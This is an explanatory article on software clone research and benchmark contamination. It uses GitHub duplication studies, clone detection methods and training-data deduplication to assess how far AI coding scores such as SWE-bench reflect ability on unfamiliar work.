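# What Code Duplication Research Implies for Measuring AI Programming Ability

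## Why does copied code matter for judging AI programmers?

AI coding models are language models that write and edit computer programs based on a user's description in ordinary words. A coding agent is a model that also reads files, runs commands and revises its work over many steps. Developers measure these systems' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that a computer can mark. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs use benchmark scores to promote new models and companies use them to choose tools. OpenAI also relies on them when it decides whether a model is safe to deploy, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

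Research on copied code is much older than AI programmers. People who write software reuse working code all the time, often by pasting it and adjusting a few lines. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) gives the example of drivers, the programs that let a computer operate a piece of hardware. When a new device resembles an old one, the programmer can start from the old driver. Researchers use the word "clone" for any piece of code that is identical or very similar to another, because it is often impossible to tell afterwards which came first, or whether anyone copied at all.

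Copied code matters for judging AI programmers because models learn from public code, and most benchmark tasks also come from public code. A model may do well on a test partly because it has already seen something close to the answer. That is a reason to discount the score, but a weaker one if ordinary programming work is as repetitive as the test.

### What a coding model learns from

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, called the training data. They split the text into tokens (for code, the smallest units of program text, such as a name, an operator or a bracket) and adjust the model to get better at predicting the next one. Much of the code comes from public repositories, where programmers store a project's files and the history of changes to them online. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*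 that developers increasingly add their users' coding sessions. StarCoder, a model with openly available training data, learned from about 250 billion tokens, and its developers then trained it further on the 35 billion tokens of Python, going through them about twice.

Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which nothing entered its training data. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish that data, so much of what researchers know about its effects comes from weaker open models.

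### How SWE-bench works

Early coding benchmarks mostly posed small, self-contained puzzles that take a few lines to solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses real programming tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. A GitHub user who finds a bug can report it by opening an issue. A contributor can then propose a fix in a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. The benchmark's 2,294 tasks come from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues kept only those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that made at least one failing test pass.

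In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The benchmark software then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The others, called regression tests, passed before and must still pass, which checks that the fix did not break anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The human-written fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution, but a model may solve the task another way.

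One of the tasks concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue is that Django's login code queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The gold patch adds two lines that stop the function early if the username or the password is missing. Most tasks need a somewhat larger change. The average gold patch changes about 33 lines in one or two files, in a project of about 438,000 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to make the change.

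In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for OpenAI, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The two figures come from different sets of tasks and different ways of running the models, but the rise is clearly large. People dispute how much of it would carry over to work the models have not seen.

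### The four types of clone

Judging whether a task is close to the training data requires a way to describe closeness, and clone research provides one. The short Python function below adds up the prices in a shopping basket.

```python
def total_price(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total = total + item.price
    return total
```

A type 1 clone is identical apart from spacing, layout and comments:

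```python
def total_price(items):
    total = 0   # running sum
    for item in items:
        total = total + item.price

    return total
```

A type 2 clone may also differ in its names and fixed values:

```python
def total_weight(parcels):
    result = 0
    for parcel in parcels:
        result = result + parcel.weight
    return result
```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has added, removed or changed whole statements:

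```python
def total_price(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        if item.in_stock:
            total = total + item.price
    return round(total, 2)
```

A type 4 clone does the same job with different text:

```python
def total_price(items):
    return sum(item.price for item in items)
```

These definitions come from Svajlenko and Roy's *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020), which regards types 1 and 2 as well defined and types 3 and 4 as fuzzy. Researchers disagree about how many lines may change before a type 3 clone stops being a clone, and about whether two programs that sort a list by different procedures are type 4 clones. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that the wording of the definitions also varies between publications. Any figure for "the share of duplicated code" therefore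 depends on which types the researchers counted and how they defined them.

The parcel function has exactly the same structure as the original but computes something else, so similar code can serve different purposes. Two programmers could also easily write it independently. Roy and Cordy describe "accidental cloning", in which people who use the same library to do similar things end up with similar code. Such similarity is a particular problem with very short pieces of code like these, where a match is often meaningless. Detection tools therefore typically ignore anything below a minimum size, which Svajlenko and Roy put at 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens, depending on the tool.

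### Contamination and memorization

Contamination is the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. The training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce its problems. Developers may use question-and-answer sets in a later stage of training that resemble the test. Someone may also add the test items deliberately to raise the score. SWE-bench can be contaminated in another way, because it draws on public projects whose fixes were already public before the benchmark existed.

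Training examples can overlap with test problems without matching them word for word. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic duplicates, which are training examples with the same content as a test problem but different wording or code. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to flatten a list of lists into a single plain list. The benchmark's solution uses a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the top item. In the training data of an open model, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that flattens lists by calling itself on each inner list. The two solutions share little text, but a model that has learned one has in effect learned the other.

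Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific training text nearly word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a strict definition, under which a passage is memorized if the model produces it exactly when given the tokens that came before it in the training data. The model must always choose the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contain a sentence with somebody's phone number, a model that completes the number from the sentence's opening words has memorized it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that verbatim recall often results from a passage occurring many times in the training data, so copying makes memorization more likely.

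A model can benefit from contamination without memorizing anything. OpenAI compares this to students who see an exam in advance. They may not know the answers by heart, but they will do better than students who did not see it. A model can also retain a function's logic but lose its text, and so produce a type 4 clone of its training data. Meeus and colleagues looked for this by having models complete functions from their training data, given only the opening, and running the original and new versions on the same inputs. To separate memory from skill, they counted a function as memorized only if a reference model, as similar as possible but without the same exposure to that code, failed to produce an equivalent. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed as memorized in logic but not in text. This small share comes from functions picked for their distinctive logic, such as fixed business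 rules. It also does not capture everything the models retained, because some of the reference models had been exposed to part of the code earlier.

Jimenez and colleagues propose testing a model only on issues filed after its training cutoff. This keeps the actual fix out of the training data, but the data may still contain similar code, because a bug from last week can be a type 3 clone of a bug from ten years ago.

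### The argument in steps

The case for discounting coding scores has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Much software repeats earlier software. This calls for counting: researchers take large collections of code and measure what share of the files, lines or token sequences also occurs elsewhere. They need some way of setting incidental similarity aside, or every program that uses a popular library will look like a copy.
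2. Models learned from that software. For open models, researchers can search the training data. For closed ones the evidence is indirect, such as a model reciting a gold patch that nobody has shown it.
3. Models do better on tasks close to what they learned. A correlation is not enough, because familiar tasks may simply be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found this very pattern in problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, where easier problems more often had a semantic duplicate in the training data. Experiments are better. Researchers can add test items to the training data on purpose and compare the results, a line of work that *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews. They can also score one model on test files with and without near copies in its training set, as Allamanis (2018) did in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication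 in Machine Learning Models of Code*.
4. Benchmark tasks come from the same public software. For SWE-bench the origin of every task is on record. The distance takes more work, meaning how much of each gold patch matches something in the training data, and how exactly.
5. So the scores overstate ability on new work. To show this, researchers need results on tasks without a close match, and an estimate of how much real work consists of such tasks.

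The fifth step does not follow from the other four. It also leans heavily on the word "new".

### Three senses of "new"

Code can be new in the sense that nobody has written that exact text, but this is easy to achieve. Changing the names in the shopping-basket function may be enough, and almost any program of a few hundred lines will be new in this sense.

Code can also be new because it combines familiar parts. A clinic might want a program that links its appointment calendar to a payment service and sends patients reminders in three languages. Each part has been built many times, but perhaps never together under that clinic's rules. Most commercial software that people call new is probably new in this way.

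Then there are new methods, ways of solving a problem that nobody knew before. Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, was a new method when it was invented, but a merge sort written today is not, even if its wording is original.

Studies of code duplication mostly measure text. A program can consist almost entirely of token sequences found in other software and still combine them in a way nobody has before, just as an original novel uses words from the dictionary. So a high rate of duplication does not show that a model trained on the code can only repeat it. Producing text nobody has written doesn't show much about a model's ability either. SWE-bench tasks are mostly small repairs to existing projects, so they only slightly test whether a model can build new combinations, and they hardly test whether it can invent methods.

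### When a familiar test is the right test

Allamanis gave an early warning about duplicated test data, but he also gives a strong reason not to overreact to it. He writes that duplication does harm only when it doesn't reflect the work people will use the tool for. His example is JSNice, which restores readable variable names to scrambled JavaScript. Its makers told him that users often submitted code with pieces of well-known libraries bundled in. A model that recognizes code it has seen before is useful to them, and Allamanis agreed that JSNice should learn from the duplicates.

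For autocompletion, by contrast, he assumed that a programmer typing one token at a time does not need suggestions for duplicate code, because the programmer would paste that code instead. This was reasonable for the tools of 2018, but it fits coding agents badly because people now give them whole tasks, including the parts they would once have pasted.

Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Call a task familiar if it has a close match in the training data. Suppose a model solves a share *a* of familiar tasks and a smaller share *b* of unfamiliar ones, and that familiar tasks make up a fraction *p* of the benchmark and *q* of real work. Then:

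benchmark score − success rate on real work = (*p* − *q*) × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a model solves 90% of familiar tasks and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 80% of the benchmark is familiar, so it scores 82%. If 80% of real work is also familiar, the model will succeed on 82% of real work, and the score is accurate even though the model is much worse at unfamiliar tasks. If only 30% of real work is familiar, the success rate falls to 62%. The first four steps of the argument concern *p* and the gap between *a* and *b*, but they don't establish *q*.

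The formula understates how much benchmarks overstate ability, because it treats a familiar benchmark task and a familiar real task as equally easy. A company's bug may resemble many public bugs, but its fix is not usually in the training data. The fix for the Django login issue is public, and GPT-5.2 reproduced it in OpenAI's testing from the task's ID and part of its description. Exposure to the actual fix therefore inflates a benchmark score even if real work is highly repetitive. When a benchmark task only resembles public code, the score may need no discount or a large one, depending on how closely the code that companies pay for resembles the code on GitHub.

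## How do researchers detect and count duplicated code?

To measure how closely benchmark tasks resemble public code, researchers need a rule for deciding when two pieces of code match. They use several rules, which can give different results even for a pair of five-line functions. The first function below is the shopping-basket function from the previous section. The second is a copy with the function and loop variable renamed and the last line changed to round the total to two decimal places.

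```python
def total_price(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total = total + item.price
    return total
```

```python
def basket_total(items):
    total = 0
    for product in items:
        total = total + product.price
    return round(total, 2)
```

Most programmers would call this an edited copy, which makes it a type 3 clone. Detection tools would skip functions this short, but these are small enough to score by hand.

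### Hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. Identical texts always produce the same string, and different texts almost never do. To find identical files, researchers hash every file and look for strings that occur more than once. This takes little computation because they don't have to compare the files with each other.

Adding a comment changes a file's hash, so researchers also use a token hash, which ignores such changes. DéjàVu, a 2017 map of copied files on GitHub that Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023) reprints, used both hashes. To compute the token hash, the DéjàVu researchers removed comments, spaces and punctuation, counted how often each remaining token occurred, and hashed the list of counts. In the first function above, "total" occurs four times, "items" and "item" twice each, and seven other tokens once each. Two files with the same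 tokens in a different order would get the same hash, but the researchers found no such case in the pairs they sampled.

The token hash catches the type 1 clone from the previous section, which only added a comment and a blank line. It misses the pair above because the counts differ, and the file hash misses that pair too.

### Shared tokens

SourcererCC, a detection tool that DéjàVu also used, doesn't require the counts to be identical. Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, define the overlap of two pieces of code as the number of tokens they share, counting repeats:

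overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B|

Here A ∩ B means whatever A and B have in common, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Two pieces are clones if the overlap reaches a chosen share θ of the larger piece, rounded up to a whole token:

overlap(A, B) ≥ θ × max(|A|, |B|)

Excluding operators and punctuation, the first function has 15 tokens, the second has 17, and they share 12. DéjàVu set θ at 80%, which requires 14 shared tokens, so the pair is not a clone. Sajnani and colleagues tested the same tool at 70%, which would count the pair as a clone because it requires only 12.

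NiCad, an older detector, replaces names with a placeholder before comparing code, so the first four of the five lines in the two functions match. This makes edited copies much easier to find. On a large test set, NiCad found 95% of the type 3 clones that were 70% to 90% similar, while SourcererCC found 61%. But unrelated code, such as the parcel function from the previous section, also looks more alike without its names. Sajnani and colleagues checked 390 of SourcererCC's matches by hand and judged 355 (91%) to be real clones. The other 35 were mostly incidental similarity, such as unrelated functions that used the same library in the same way. For CCFinder, which does replace names, they cite earlier measurements of 60% to 72%.

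Any such tool also has to avoid comparing every piece of code with every other. Lopes, in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, calculated that comparing 262 million JavaScript files in pairs, at a hundredth of a second per comparison, would take almost 22 million years. The calculation counts every pair twice, but the corrected figure of about 11 million years is still impractical.

SourcererCC avoids this with an inverted index, which lists the pieces of code that contain each token. The tool then compares only pieces listed under the same token. To shorten the index, it sorts each piece's tokens from rarest to most common and indexes only the first few. Suppose two pieces have five tokens each and must share four to count as duplicates. Each can have at most one token that the other lacks, so the rarest token they share must be first or second in both lists. The index therefore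 needs only the first two tokens of each piece. Since these are rare names rather than common words like "for" or "return", the tool never has to compare most unrelated pieces.

A second filter uses the position of a shared token. For example, one piece might have the tokens a, b, c, d and another b, c, d, e, f, with four in common again required. Their first shared token is b. Only two tokens follow b in the first piece, so the pieces can share at most three, and the tool drops the pair. With these two filters, SourcererCC searched 250 million lines of Java on a single workstation in four and a half days.

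### Token sequences

Counting tokens ignores their order. The alternative is to cut the code into overlapping sequences of a fixed length. With a length of three, the first function begins "def total_price items", then "total_price items total", and so on. Researchers then compare the two sets of distinct sequences, usually with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A ∪ B means everything that occurs in either set, so the score runs from 0 for no common sequences to 1 for identical sets. Containment divides by the size of one set only:

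C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The containment of document A in document B is the share of A's sequences that also occur in B. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* introduced this measure to capture "roughly contained", and resemblance to capture "roughly the same".

The first function has 13 distinct three-token sequences and the second has 15. They share four, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/24, or 0.17, and the containment of the first function in the second is 4/13, or 0.31. With five-token sequences, both scores are zero, because every such sequence in the first function includes one of the changed names. With single tokens, the Jaccard similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. *Code2Doc* (2025), a collection of functions with their documentation, removes near copies in roughly this way.

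Sequence matching works worst on short functions, because a few edits change almost all of their sequences. It works better for finding long passages copied with little editing. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which can reveal a copied passage in two otherwise different documents.

Containment matters most when the two texts differ greatly in length. Suppose a benchmark problem with 100 distinct sequences appears in full on a web page with 10,000. The Jaccard similarity is only 0.01, but the containment of the problem in the page is 1. Reflection AI, a company that releases open models, uses containment for this reason when it removes test material from its training data. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it deletes any training document that contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token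 sequences.

### MinHash

Calculating the exact Jaccard similarity for every pair of documents would take far too long on a collection the size of a model's training data. MinHash estimates it from a short summary of each document. A program hashes every sequence in two documents with the same hash function and keeps only the smallest result from each document. The sequence with the smallest result overall is equally likely to be any of the distinct sequences in the two documents, and the two results match only if that sequence occurs in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with, say, 128 hash functions gives each document a signature of 128 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the documents' similarity.

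The program still has to find the pairs worth checking. It splits each signature into *r* groups of *b* numbers, and treats two documents as candidates if they agree on every number in at least one group. This is called locality-sensitive hashing. For a pair with Jaccard similarity *s*, the chance of becoming a candidate is:

1 − (1 − *s*^*b*)^*r*

*Zyda* (2024), a large open collection of training text, used 9 groups of 13 numbers to find documents that were at least 80% similar. By the formula, a pair that is 90% similar has a 93% chance of becoming a candidate, but a pair at the 80% threshold has only a 40% chance. The method therefore misses some pairs that meet its definition of a duplicate. Reflection AI, which calculates the exact similarity of each candidate in a later stage of training, notes that this check removes false matches but cannot recover missed ones, and that paraphrases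 and translations may score low.

### Embeddings and judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a piece of text or code. Code that does similar things should get similar lists, even if it is written differently. Researchers can search a collection for the closest matches and have a person or a language model judge them. TRACER, a detector of benchmark contamination by Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), applies this method to descriptions of programming tasks.

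Whether two functions count as clones depends on what the judge considers the same job. If two items cost 0.1 and 0.2, the first basket function returns 0.30000000000000004, because computers store such fractions imprecisely, and the second returns 0.3. The functions are the same if only their main purpose matters, but not if their results must be identical. The prompt in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) instructs a language model to answer 1 if two functions are semantic clones and 0 if they are not, but doesn't specify how closely their behaviour must agree.

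The table puts the results for the pair together.

| Method | Result for the pair | Clone? |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Hashes differ | No |
| Token hash | Hashes differ | No |
| Shared tokens, 80% threshold | 12 shared, 14 needed | No |
| Shared tokens, 70% threshold | 12 shared, 12 needed | Yes |
| Matching lines after replacing names, 70% threshold | 4 of 5 lines | Yes |
| Jaccard on five-token sequences, 0.7 threshold | 0 | No |
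| Judge, identical results required | Results can differ | No |
| Judge, same main purpose required | Both add up prices | Yes |

### Unit, threshold and denominator

A statement such as "half of this code is duplicated" can describe very different collections, depending on three choices.

Measured duplication depends partly on whether researchers count lines, functions, files or whole projects. Suppose a project has ten files with ten functions each, and one function in every file was copied from elsewhere. No file is a copy, 10% of the functions are copies, and 100% of the files contain copied code. Published figures differ for the same reason. Máj compares two earlier studies of open-source programs. In one, 46% of Java files were associated with an exact clone of some block of code. The other looked for blocks of at least 15 statements that 20 Java projects shared with 22 popular frameworks,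 and found none in 11 of the projects. Because the studies counted different things, they disagree much less than they appear to.

The threshold matters just as much. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) treated files as near copies at a Jaccard similarity of 0.7, using five-token sequences. For the coding model *aiXcoder-7B* (2024), the threshold was 0.85. Both teams removed near copies from their training data, but aiXcoder-7B's data could have kept many files that StarCoder 2's threshold would have removed. Zyda's developers tried 40% and 80% on the same text. At 80%, most of the matches looked very similar, while at 40% they also began to find the same content in different formats. Allamanis counted two files as duplicates only if two Jaccard scores passed separate thresholds.

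The percentage of duplicated code can change with the denominator, the total it is measured against, even when everyone agrees on the matches. DéjàVu's method for comparing projects illustrates this. Suppose project A has four files, three of which also occur in project B. Then 75% of A is in B. B has 20 files, and four of them match files in A because B contains one of the files twice, so only 20% of B is in A. Either figure would be a fair measure of how much the projects overlap.

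Researchers also have to decide which copies to count. If three files out of ten are identical, 30% have a copy, but removing the duplicates would delete only 20%, since one of the three stays. Near copies are harder to count. As Princeton University's *Finding near-duplicate documents* points out, file A may be a near copy of B, and B of C, without A being a near copy of C. The number of files left after deduplication then depends on how the program groups near copies.

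A duplication figure is usable only when reported with the unit counted, the minimum length, the similarity threshold, and the collection searched. Sajnani and colleagues found that 51% of Java functions longer than ten lines, in a collection of 25,000 open-source projects, had at least one match elsewhere in the collection at 70% token overlap. Shortening that to "51% of Java code is copied" would be wrong because it ignores the exclusion of short functions, treats incidental similarity as copying, and turns a share of functions into a share of code, even though functions vary in length.

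### Why type 4 clones are hard to find

All the text-based methods start from shared tokens, but type 4 clones may share few, so the alternative is to compare what the programs do. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Researchers can instead run both programs on sample inputs or train a model to recognize similar behaviour, but then they need a reliable set of known clones to test the method.

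The most widely used test set, BigCloneBench, is badly flawed for this purpose. Its makers chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and asked judges whether individual Java functions performed them. A function counted even if the task was only a small part of what it did. A program then labelled every pair of functions that shared a task as clones, which produced 8.9 million pairs from about 15,000 functions. One function that uploads a file to a server was labelled a clone of functions that copy files and of functions that connect to servers. More than 95% of the pairs fall into the category with the least similar text, where type 4 clones should be.

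In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from this category. They estimate that 93.9% of the category's pairs are not clones, if a clone means that both functions have the same main purpose. A looser definition would give a lower figure. The two researchers initially disagreed about 42 pairs, but the estimate would still be 84.4% if all 42 were clones. Some labels are wrong under any definition. For example, BigCloneBench lists two functions as transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns), but one calculates distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

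SourcererCC found 0% of the pairs in this category, but most of those pairs aren't clones, so the tool was usually right to reject them. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how many real type 4 clones it misses. High scores are also unreliable, because a program that labelled every pair in the full dataset a clone would get an F1 score of 98.4%. F1 combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that are reported. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that the faulty labels could affect results in 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed.

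Better test sets exist, and embeddings do well on them. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tried seven embedding models on six other datasets, most of them built from solutions to programming-contest problems, and all seven separated clones from other pairs far better there than on BigCloneBench. But contest solutions are an easy case because two programs either solve the same stated problem or they don't, while ordinary company code rarely comes with a clear statement of its purpose.

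Detectors that learn from examples also do worse on unfamiliar functions, a weakness that people suspect in coding models too. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025) tested six leading detectors on functions whose purpose had not appeared in their training data, and all six did significantly worse. An automated search for type 4 clones of a benchmark task is therefore least reliable when the task is unusual, which is also when a hidden near copy in a coding model's training data would help the model most.

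## How much public code is a copy of other public code?

The best-known count of copied code on GitHub comes from the 2017 study DéjàVu. Lopes, Máj and six colleagues downloaded 4.5 million projects with code in Java, C or C++, Python or JavaScript. They left out forks, which are copies of whole projects made with GitHub's fork button, and analyzed only the current version of each file, for a total of 428 million files.

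In the abstract, the researchers write that these 428 million files include only 85 million unique ones and that, in other words, 70% of the code on GitHub consists of clones. A file with many identical copies counts once toward the 85 million. The 70% is inconsistent with the file counts, because 85 million is 20% of 428 million, which leaves 80%. The full paper supports the higher figure, with 427.8 million files and 84.9 million different contents.

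The researchers never show how they arrived at 70%. The most likely source is a plain average of the copy rates in the four languages (40%, 73%, 71% and 94%), which comes to 69.5%. That average gives Java's 73 million files the same weight as JavaScript's 262 million. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) repeated the figure as "almost 70% of the code", and *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) repeated it as 70% of GitHub files.

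The researchers compared files by file hash, by token hash, and with SourcererCC at 80% shared tokens. The table shows how many distinct files remained at each level, as a share of all files in the language.

| | Java | C/C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 72.9 million | 61.6 million | 31.6 million | 261.7 million |
| Different by file hash | 60% | 27% | 29% | 6% |
| Different by token hash | 56% | 23% | 27% | 5% |
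| No near match at 80% shared tokens | 30% | 13% | 19% | 3% |

A file in the last row may still have thousands of identical copies, because the researchers merged identical files before they ran SourcererCC. The rates also include copies within a single project.

JavaScript's repetition looks extreme on every measure, but nearly all of it is exact. In Java, exact copies are less common and edited copies are more common. After the researchers merged files with the same token hash, 46% of the remaining Java files still had a near match, the highest share of the four languages.

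### What people copy

The most common file in the collection is the empty file, which accounts for about 2.2 million Python files (7% of them) and almost a million JavaScript files. To test whether trivial files explain the high duplication rates, the researchers repeated the count without files of fewer than 50 tokens. That removed 38% of the JavaScript files and 26% of the Python files, but the share of distinct files rose by only one percentage point in JavaScript, to 7%, and two in Python, to 31%. It stayed the same in Java and C++.

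Libraries are a much larger source of copies. Lopes, Máj and their colleagues traced the origins of 80 of the most copied files in each language, drawn from four size groups. Most came from a few well-known libraries. In JavaScript, 78 of the 80 belonged to packages from npm, the language's package manager. The researchers had expected small files to come from tutorials and from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, but found none that did.

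npm is a program that downloads the libraries a project needs, along with the libraries that those libraries need, into a folder called node_modules. Anyone can download them again, so GitHub recommends leaving the folder out of the repository. But 6% of the JavaScript projects included it, and those projects' npm folders held almost 70% of all JavaScript files. They typically contained 63 different packages, and one contained 1,261. Another project consisted of 46,281 files, all of them npm packages that its owner used elsewhere. Some of these programmers were only following instructions. According to a blog post about *DéjàVu*, npm's official advice until 2015 was to commit the packages to the repository.

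Without the npm files, JavaScript's copy rate falls only from 94% to 89%, because programmers also paste in libraries by hand. In a new sample of 80 that excluded npm files, 43 were versions or parts of jQuery, a library that used to be on almost every website. Across all four languages, removing the npm files would lower the copy rate from 80% to roughly 68%. The abstract's figure of 70% is close to that, but it describes the collection with npm included.

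Files that are similar but not identical arise differently from exact copies. The researchers examined 20 random pairs that SourcererCC had matched in each of four languages. In 46 of the 80 pairs, a program had generated both files. For example, Django creates a set of starting files for every new website, and 17 of the 20 Python pairs were variants of these. About a quarter of the pairs were deliberate copies with small changes, mostly in C and C++. Most of the rest were incidentally similar or were two versions of the same library file. The samples are too small for exact shares, but they suggest that many near copies exist because people used the same tool.

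Some people copied entire projects. In 31% of JavaScript projects, at least 80% of the files also appeared in another project, compared with 16% in C and C++, 11% in Python and 9% in Java. The researchers found the "Hello World" template of PhoneGap, a toolkit for mobile apps, intact in 1,746 projects. They also found several dozen identical copies of a homework assignment, apparently from students who copied the teacher's code and never uploaded their own work.

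The share of copied files varies greatly with the choice of projects. It was higher in larger projects and tended to be lower in projects with more commits (saved changes). Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", it was 9% in Java, 28% in Python, 41% in C and C++ and 44% in JavaScript. Training data drawn mainly from popular projects would therefore contain a much smaller share of copies than the 80% figure, even without filtering.

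### Newer and larger counts

World of Code is a research collection that covers nearly all public projects, on GitHub and elsewhere. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) searched its 15.7 billion distinct file versions, which came from 108 million projects, counting a project and its forks as one. For each version, they identified the project that committed it first and counted the other projects that later committed an identical copy. Only 6.9% of the versions spread to another project, but 80% of the projects contained at least one version that came from elsewhere.

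The 6.9% rate is much lower than DéjàVu's mostly because the denominators differ. Jahanshahi and colleagues counted each version once, no matter how many projects had it, while DéjàVu counted every file. The World of Code data can be roughly converted to a count that includes repeated copies. The 1.08 billion copied versions account for 23.9 billion copies in other projects. Adding the 15.7 billion originals gives 39.6 billion, of which 60% are copies. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because World of Code also includes old versions, images and other languages, and this calculation counts a version only once per project.

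Changing the denominator also reverses the ranking of languages. In JavaScript, 5.5% of versions spread to another project within two years, compared with 7.8% in Java and 15.2% in C. JavaScript has the most copies in DéjàVu because people copied a small number of files very many times.

The share of new file versions copied to another project within two years has fallen since 2006. In JavaScript it fell more steeply from around 2010, when npm appeared, and levelled off at about 7% in 2013. Jahanshahi and colleagues think programmers copied less because they could install libraries, but stress that they have not tested this. If they are right, programmers copied less but relied on other people's code as much as before. Their method misses copied files that somebody edited before committing, so the true amount of copying is higher.

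Software Heritage, an archive that aims to preserve all public source code, stores each distinct file only once, so its size shows how much different code exists but not how often people copied it. Rousseau and colleagues report about 4 billion distinct files in February 2018. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) reports more than 12 billion in February 2023, and *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) reports more than 17 billion by January 2024. Chopra gives 30.2 billion for October 2026.

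The archive has grown more slowly than researchers once expected. Rousseau and colleagues dated each file by its earliest commit and estimated that the number of original files doubles about every 22 months. At that pace, the archive would now hold more than 100 billion of them. It has instead doubled in size about every three years, either because the growth of public code has slowed or because the archive has not collected everything.

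Even the 30.2 billion overstates how much original code there is, because changing one character creates a new distinct file. Chopra, of the code-hosting company GitLab, measured this in a random sample of 306 active public repositories. In a typical one, all versions of all files add up to 19 times the size of the current code, and only 8.7% of a changed file is text that the repository did not already contain. In 25 large, long-running projects, the median was 89 times. He also analyzed the changes in 19 of those projects, where only 1.9% of a changed file was new. Most files in Software Heritage are therefore probably light edits of other files in the archive.

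### What developers remove before training

Copies on GitHub affect a model only if they reach its training data. Allamanis repeated the DéjàVu analysis on ten collections of code that researchers had used for machine learning. Developers of coding models now routinely deduplicate. In a typical procedure, described in *Granite Code Models* (2024), IBM removed identical documents, then kept one from each group of near copies with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes a procedure that also keeps one file per group, preferring the copy from the project with the most stars and forks. Either procedure would reduce thousands of identical jQuery files to one, but would keep versions of jQuery that differ enough.

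The amount of duplicate code that developers remove depends heavily on their settings for detecting it. The developers of The Stack, an open collection of code for training models, originally counted files as near copies at a Jaccard similarity of 0.85 on single tokens. Chopra reports that the developers of SantaCoder, a later model, changed the threshold to 0.7 on five-token sequences and removed another 16% to 20% of the files.

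The largest recent example is *UltraData-Code* (2026), which cut its collection by 44%, to 3.98 billion files. That cut included 472 million data files already marked for removal. Without them, the search for near copies started with about 6.6 billion files and removed 2.7 billion, or 40%.

That 40% is lower than the share of files with a near copy, because the developers kept half of each group instead of a single file. To remove 2.7 billion files this way, they must have had at least 5.3 billion files in groups, so at least 80% of all files had a near copy by their measure. The similarity to DéjàVu's 80% is a coincidence, since DéjàVu counts surplus exact copies, but the new estimate shows that public code is still highly repetitive. It also shows that a "deduplicated" collection can contain many near copies.

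When removing duplicates, developers must also decide whether to compare files or whole repositories. *OpenCoder* (2024), which describes an open coding model, tested both on 485 million Python files from GitHub. Comparing repositories removes a project that is nearly the same as another, but keeps a file that two otherwise different projects share. It left almost three times as many tokens as comparing files, and then comparing the remaining files could remove another 68% of the data. The paper recommends comparing files. The developers of DeepSeek-Coder compared repositories, according to Chopra, so their model probably saw common library files many more times than OpenCoder did.

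Duplication is also common in other training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open general-purpose language model, reports that exact duplicates made up 66% of the documents and were removed. Removing near copies and repeated passages then reduced the remaining 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

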